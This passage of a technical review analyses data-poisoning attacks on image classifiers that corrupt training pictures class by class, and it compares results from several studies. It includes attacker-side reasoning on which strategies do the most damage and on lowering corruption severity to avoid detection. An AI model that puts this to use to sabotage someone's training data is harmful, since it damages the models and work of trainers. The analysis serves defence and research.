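| All of one class | 10% | 2.7% | 94.7% | 85.5% |
| All of three classes | 30% | 0.6% | 94.0% | 66.0% |
| All of five classes | 50% | 2.9% | 93.2% | 48.1% |
| Random pictures | 20% | | | 94.0% |
| Random pictures | 50% | | | 92.9% |
| Random pictures | 80% | | | 86.3% |
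| Random pictures | 90% | | | 85.7% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 94.7%. Altering half the training pictures lowered accuracy by about 47 points when those pictures made up five complete classes, but by less than two points when they were scattered across classes. Altering a single complete class did as much damage as altering 90% of the pictures at random.

The altered classes can be a tiny part of the dataset. Yu and colleagues also trained a face-recognition network on pictures of 10,575 people and altered the training pictures of 50 of them, less than 0.5%. The network recognised those 50 people in 13.6% of test pictures, compared with over 80% for everyone else. This is encouraging for people who don't want such a system to recognise them, but they would have to alter every picture of themselves. Clean pictures posted by friends would make the attack incomplete.

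### Class-specific blur on part of a dataset

Sadasivan and colleagues blurred between 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10 with their class-specific filters. For each percentage, they also trained a network on the clean images alone, which shows whether including the blurred images made the network worse than leaving them out.

| Share blurred | Clean and blurred pictures | Clean pictures alone | Difference |
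| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 94.66% | | |
| 20% | 93.28% | 93.75% | −0.47 |
| 40% | 91.34% | 92.56% | −1.22 |
| 60% | 89.91% | 89.77% | +0.14 |
| 80% | 85.61% | 84.30% | +1.31 |
| 100% | 18.48% | | |

Blurring the first 80% of the training pictures lowered accuracy by 9 points, and blurring the remaining 20% lowered it by another 67, so most of an attacker's blurring would do little damage. As long as some pictures were left unblurred, the network did about as well as if it had been trained on those alone.

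Sadasivan and colleagues nevertheless describe the partial attack as effective, and it may be for a publisher who only wants their own pictures to be useless to a trainer. That publisher succeeds if adding the pictures to the clean data doesn't raise accuracy. By that standard, the blur worked well in ordinary training. It worked less well against adversarial training, where adding the blurred pictures raised accuracy by about five points, from 79.41% with the clean pictures alone to 84.34% with a mix of 80% blurred and 20% clean pictures.

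Sadasivan and colleagues also suggest poisoning only part of a dataset, in response to the objection that people would notice if every image were blurred. But leaving even a fifth of the images sharp eliminates nearly all the damage to the classifier.

How much the corruption reveals about the label doesn't explain the sudden drop in accuracy between 80% and 100%. If the blurred pictures are spread evenly over ten classes, the filters still provide 0.8 × 3.32, or 2.66, bits of information about the label when 80% of the pictures are blurred. That is more than MULTIBASE provides with every picture corrupted. The network presumably still learns to recognise the filters, but it also trains on 10,000 clean pictures, which resemble the test pictures and can be classified only by the objects in them.

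### Why clean examples break the cue

Under BAIT, clean pictures weaken the cue in a way that a short calculation can show. Suppose frogs are a poisoned class and trucks a clean one, and the attacker blurs a share $q$ of the frog pictures at random. A frog picture is then sharp with probability $1-q$, and a truck picture is always sharp. If the blur doesn't hide the object, Bayes' rule gives the following odds for a sharp picture:

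$$\frac{P(\text{frog} \mid \text{object, sharp})}{P(\text{truck} \mid \text{object, sharp})} = (1-q)\,\frac{P(\text{frog} \mid \text{object})}{P(\text{truck} \mid \text{object})}.$$

Suppose the object in a sharp picture favours "frog" by 20 to 1. If 80% of the training frogs are blurred, the picture's sharpness divides those odds by 5, and the network should still choose "frog" by 4 to 1. If 99% are blurred, sharpness divides the odds by 100, and they favour "truck" by 5 to 1. If every frog is blurred, the odds of "frog" fall to zero, however strong the evidence from the object. Most of the cue's strength therefore comes from the last few pictures the attacker corrupts.

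The same factor applies to MULTIBAIT, since half of its classes are also entirely clean. MULTIBASE and the class-specific filters should be even more sensitive to pictures left clean. If the attacker misses the same share of pictures in every class, the fact that a picture is clean doesn't favour any class. The best possible rule would then ignore the corruption cue on a clean test picture, even if only 1% of the training pictures were clean.

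A real network can't learn to recognise frogs from a handful of pictures, so the number of clean pictures matters as well as their share. One fifth of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 pictures, or 1,000 per class. In a poisoned task with ten CIFAR-100 classes, one fifth is only 100 pictures per class. A five-corruption attack on such a task might therefore still work with a larger share of clean pictures than the full-dataset results suggest, but the only results for partly corrupted tasks come from BASE and BAIT.

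### Exceptions with another class's corruption

Corrupted CIFAR-10 has a different kind of exception, in which a few pictures of each class have a corruption that normally belongs to another class. Researchers who study accidental shortcuts have used these exceptions to develop debiasing methods, which are meant to stop a network from relying on the shortcut.

Nam and colleagues' method trains one network to rely on the shortcut and gives extra weight to the pictures that are difficult for that network. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, added a step that learns separate features for the object and the corruption, then swaps the corruption features between pictures to create artificial exceptions. They compared both methods with ordinary training on a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 made with ten randomly chosen corruptions.

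| Exceptions | Number of pictures | Ordinary training | Nam and colleagues' method | Lee and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 250 | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 25.8% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 30.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 39.4% | 50.3% | 51.1% |

Increasing the number of exceptions from 250 to 2,500 raised accuracy by about 16 points in ordinary training and by 21 or 22 with the debiasing methods. A trainer who suspects a class-dependent corruption can therefore use these methods to gain more accuracy from the exceptions an attacker leaves by mistake, but even the best of these results is far below the 80% that Nam and colleagues measured when corruption and class were unrelated.

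The test pictures were corrupted, as in Nam and colleagues' tests, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) still uses the dataset in this form. The corruption misleads the network on most of these pictures, while clean test pictures have none. This may be one reason accuracy recovers much less here than with clean leftovers. The share of exceptions was also smaller, so the two sets of results don't show how much the kind of exception matters.

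The choice of corruptions also mattered. With 5% exceptions, Lee and colleagues' method reached 60.2% and 59.3% on the two sets of corruptions that Nam and colleagues used, compared with 51.1% on the random selection. Nam and colleagues' method showed a similar gap. An attacker using ten corruptions could therefore gain or lose several points depending on which ten they used.

Knowing which corruption each picture has doesn't guarantee a better result. EnD, a method that uses this information, reached 40.3% with 5% exceptions, barely more than ordinary training. With the same share of exceptions, *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports that a newer method performed better, improving by about 5% on Group DRO, an established method that also uses this information.

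#### Many exceptions or the same few repeated

Lee and colleagues tested whether a trainer could simply show the network the exceptions more often. They varied the number of different exceptions and how often the exceptions appeared in training batches of 256 pictures.

| Different exceptions available | Exceptions in each batch | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 2 | 24.0% |
| 500 | 128 | 33.1% |
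| 2,500 | 2 | 36.7% |
| 2,500 | 128 | 47.0% |

The network did slightly better with 2,500 exceptions shown rarely than with 500 shown constantly. Repetition helped in both cases, but a network can memorise a few pictures if it sees them repeatedly. Repeating a few dozen clean pictures of a poisoned class is therefore unlikely to repair a model.

Most debiasing methods need some training pictures in which the shortcut doesn't match the label. *BiasEdit* (2026) tested several on training sets with no such pictures and found that they often did worse than random guessing on mismatched pictures. It proposes editing training pictures to create mismatches, which substantially raised accuracy on mismatched pictures. This depends on first detecting the shortcut, which a company could attempt for standard corruptions by comparing classes.

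### Poisoning part of a single task

In continual learning, Pawlak and colleagues also found that an attacker has to corrupt nearly everything. Most of their tests of what makes an attack stronger covered only single-corruption attacks:

| What they varied | BASE | BAIT | MULTIBASE and MULTIBAIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of pictures corrupted in each class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Severity | Yes | Yes | No |
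| Stored pictures from earlier tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position of the poisoned task | No | Yes | No |
| Dataset and number of classes | Yes | Yes | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet |

On CIFAR-100 with LwF, Pawlak and colleagues compared BAIT at full strength with a version that corrupted 80% of the pictures in each poisoned class. The full attack altered 2,500 pictures (5% of the training set), and the weaker one altered 2,000 (4%). Leaving 500 pictures clean, 100 in each poisoned class, removed most of the damage. This agrees with the calculation for frogs and trucks, in which 80% coverage reduces the odds by only a factor of 5.

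They then varied the share of corrupted pictures and the severity of the corruption together, for both BASE and BAIT. When they corrupted at least 90% of the pictures in each poisoned class, even milder corruptions lowered accuracy. They describe the loss in accuracy as negligible for smaller shares, even at the strongest severity.

The result for BASE is harder to explain, because its blur gives no information about the class within the poisoned task. If the damage came only from the average change in the pictures, blurring 80% of them should do roughly 80% of the damage. A loss close to zero counts against this simplest form of the coherent-shift explanation. The explanation could still hold, because a network trained on both sharp and blurred pictures of the same classes has to handle both, which may keep its weights suitable for sharp ones. When every picture is blurred, nothing in the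 new data keeps the network from adapting to blur alone.

### Weaker corruption on every picture

At severity 1, BAIT had a slight effect on the poisoned task and a negligible effect on other tasks. Pawlak and colleagues compare such a mild corruption to ordinary data augmentation. Damage to all tasks grew with severity, so they treat severity as the attacker's budget. A stronger corruption does more harm but is easier to notice.

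An attacker who wants to be less conspicuous would do better to reduce severity than to leave some pictures clean. If 80% of the pictures in a class are strongly blurred, someone who looks at ten will find eight blurred ones on average, so the attack is nearly as visible as if every picture were blurred, but it has lost most of its effect. Reducing the severity makes every picture look more normal, and intermediate levels still do part of the damage. Pawlak and colleagues' tables of detection rates don't separate the results by severity, so it is unknown how much this lowers the risk of detection.

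A mild corruption can still ruin a classifier when it covers the whole dataset and each class has its own corruption. Sadasivan and colleagues' weakest filters ruined classifiers in ordinary training, and Nam and colleagues' mildest corruptions left accuracy at 35%. Two differences may explain why the mildest version of BAIT was nearly harmless. Its blur only separates ten classes into two groups, so the network still has to learn the objects. The network had also already learned to recognise 70 other classes from sharp pictures, which may make it easier to learn slightly blurred objects than to rely on the blur.

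An attacker who uses several corruptions has to set a severity for each. Reducing them all to the same level could leave one too weak for the network to use and another still obvious to a person. The attacker could adjust each one separately, but that would mean testing how a network responds, which takes more skill than running public code.

### Stored pictures from earlier tasks

Storing 2,000 pictures protected the other classes against BAIT as well as BASE, and on CIFAR-100 as well as CIFAR-10. The table compares the losses with those under LwF. Some figures are calculated from the totals and could be off by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

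| Dataset and attack | Poisoned task, LwF | Poisoned task, stored pictures | Other tasks, LwF | Other tasks, stored pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, BASE | −10.3 | −74.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, BAIT | −8.3 | about −40 | −16.1 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, BASE | −16.2 | −42.9 | −8.4 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, BAIT | −17.4 | −22.4 | −7.2 | 0.0 |

With stored pictures, neither attack harmed the other tasks, so the supplier described by Pawlak and colleagues, who cares about those tasks, would have achieved nothing. Accuracy on the poisoned classes was much lower than under LwF, and BASE reduced it to zero on both datasets.

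A small number of stored pictures was enough to keep the old classes from losing accuracy. If the model on CIFAR-100 divided its storage evenly, it had fewer than 30 pictures for each of the 70 old classes when it reached the poisoned task, along with 5,000 new pictures. Even 100 clean pictures per class in an otherwise blurred dataset would probably not teach a network those classes from scratch, but this model had already learned the old classes and only needed to retain them.

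Storing pictures doesn't always reduce the total damage. On CIFAR-10, BASE lowered overall accuracy by 14.5 points with stored pictures but only 2.7 with LwF, because the poisoned classes lost much more when pictures were stored. Storing pictures did reduce BAIT's damage, from 14.5 points with LwF to 7.8. BASE therefore did more total damage than BAIT on CIFAR-10 only with stored pictures, but on CIFAR-100 it did more with or without them. Five corruptions would probably do about as much harm as one here, as they did in joint training.

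This protection relies on the stored pictures being clean. They are clean during the poisoned task because Pawlak and colleagues assume that the attacker corrupts only one task, an assumption they call unrealistic for methods with memory. After that task, the model presumably stores some of the corrupted pictures too. It would then keep training on blurred frogs and never on sharp ones, which may be why accuracy on the poisoned classes stayed at zero.

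### How many classes the attacker controls

BASE's total loss was larger on the datasets with more classes. Dividing each loss by the accuracy without an attack makes the datasets easier to compare:

| LwF | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classes in the poisoned task | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of all training pictures in that task | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| BASE | 4% (2.7 points) | 20% (9.7 points) | 28% (11.6 points) |
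| BAIT | 24% (14.5 points) | 18% (8.9 points) | 15% (6.2 points) |
| MULTIBASE | not tested | 17% (8.3 points) | 5% (1.9 points) |
| MULTIBAIT | not tested | 11% (5.6 points) | 11% (4.4 points) |

BASE removed a larger share of the model's accuracy from one dataset to the next, even though the poisoned task made up less of the data in the two larger datasets. MULTIBASE was much weaker on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, so having more classes doesn't strengthen every attack. The networks and images also differed between datasets, so the number of classes may not explain either change.

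Controlling the right task could matter more than controlling many classes. BAIT did the most damage in the first of five equal-sized CIFAR-10 tasks. But in the CIFAR-100 sequence, the first task has 50 classes and 25,000 pictures, five times as many of each as any later task. A supplier would have to provide half the dataset to corrupt that task completely.

The number of classes also limits which strategies are possible. MULTIBASE with five corruptions needs at least five classes, and MULTIBAIT needs ten. A supplier of a single class can use only one corruption if every picture must have the same one. In joint training that is enough to ruin the class, but in continual learning without stored pictures the task would have no clean class to contrast with it.

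A supplier with two classes could blur the frogs and add noise to the trucks. This gives 1 bit of information about the label, the same as blurring only the frogs, but requires altering twice as many pictures. It also leaves no class associated with sharp pictures, and that association seems to have caused much of BAIT's damage to other tasks on CIFAR-10. A second corruption would probably weaken the attack in a batch this small, although Pawlak and colleagues did not test this combination.
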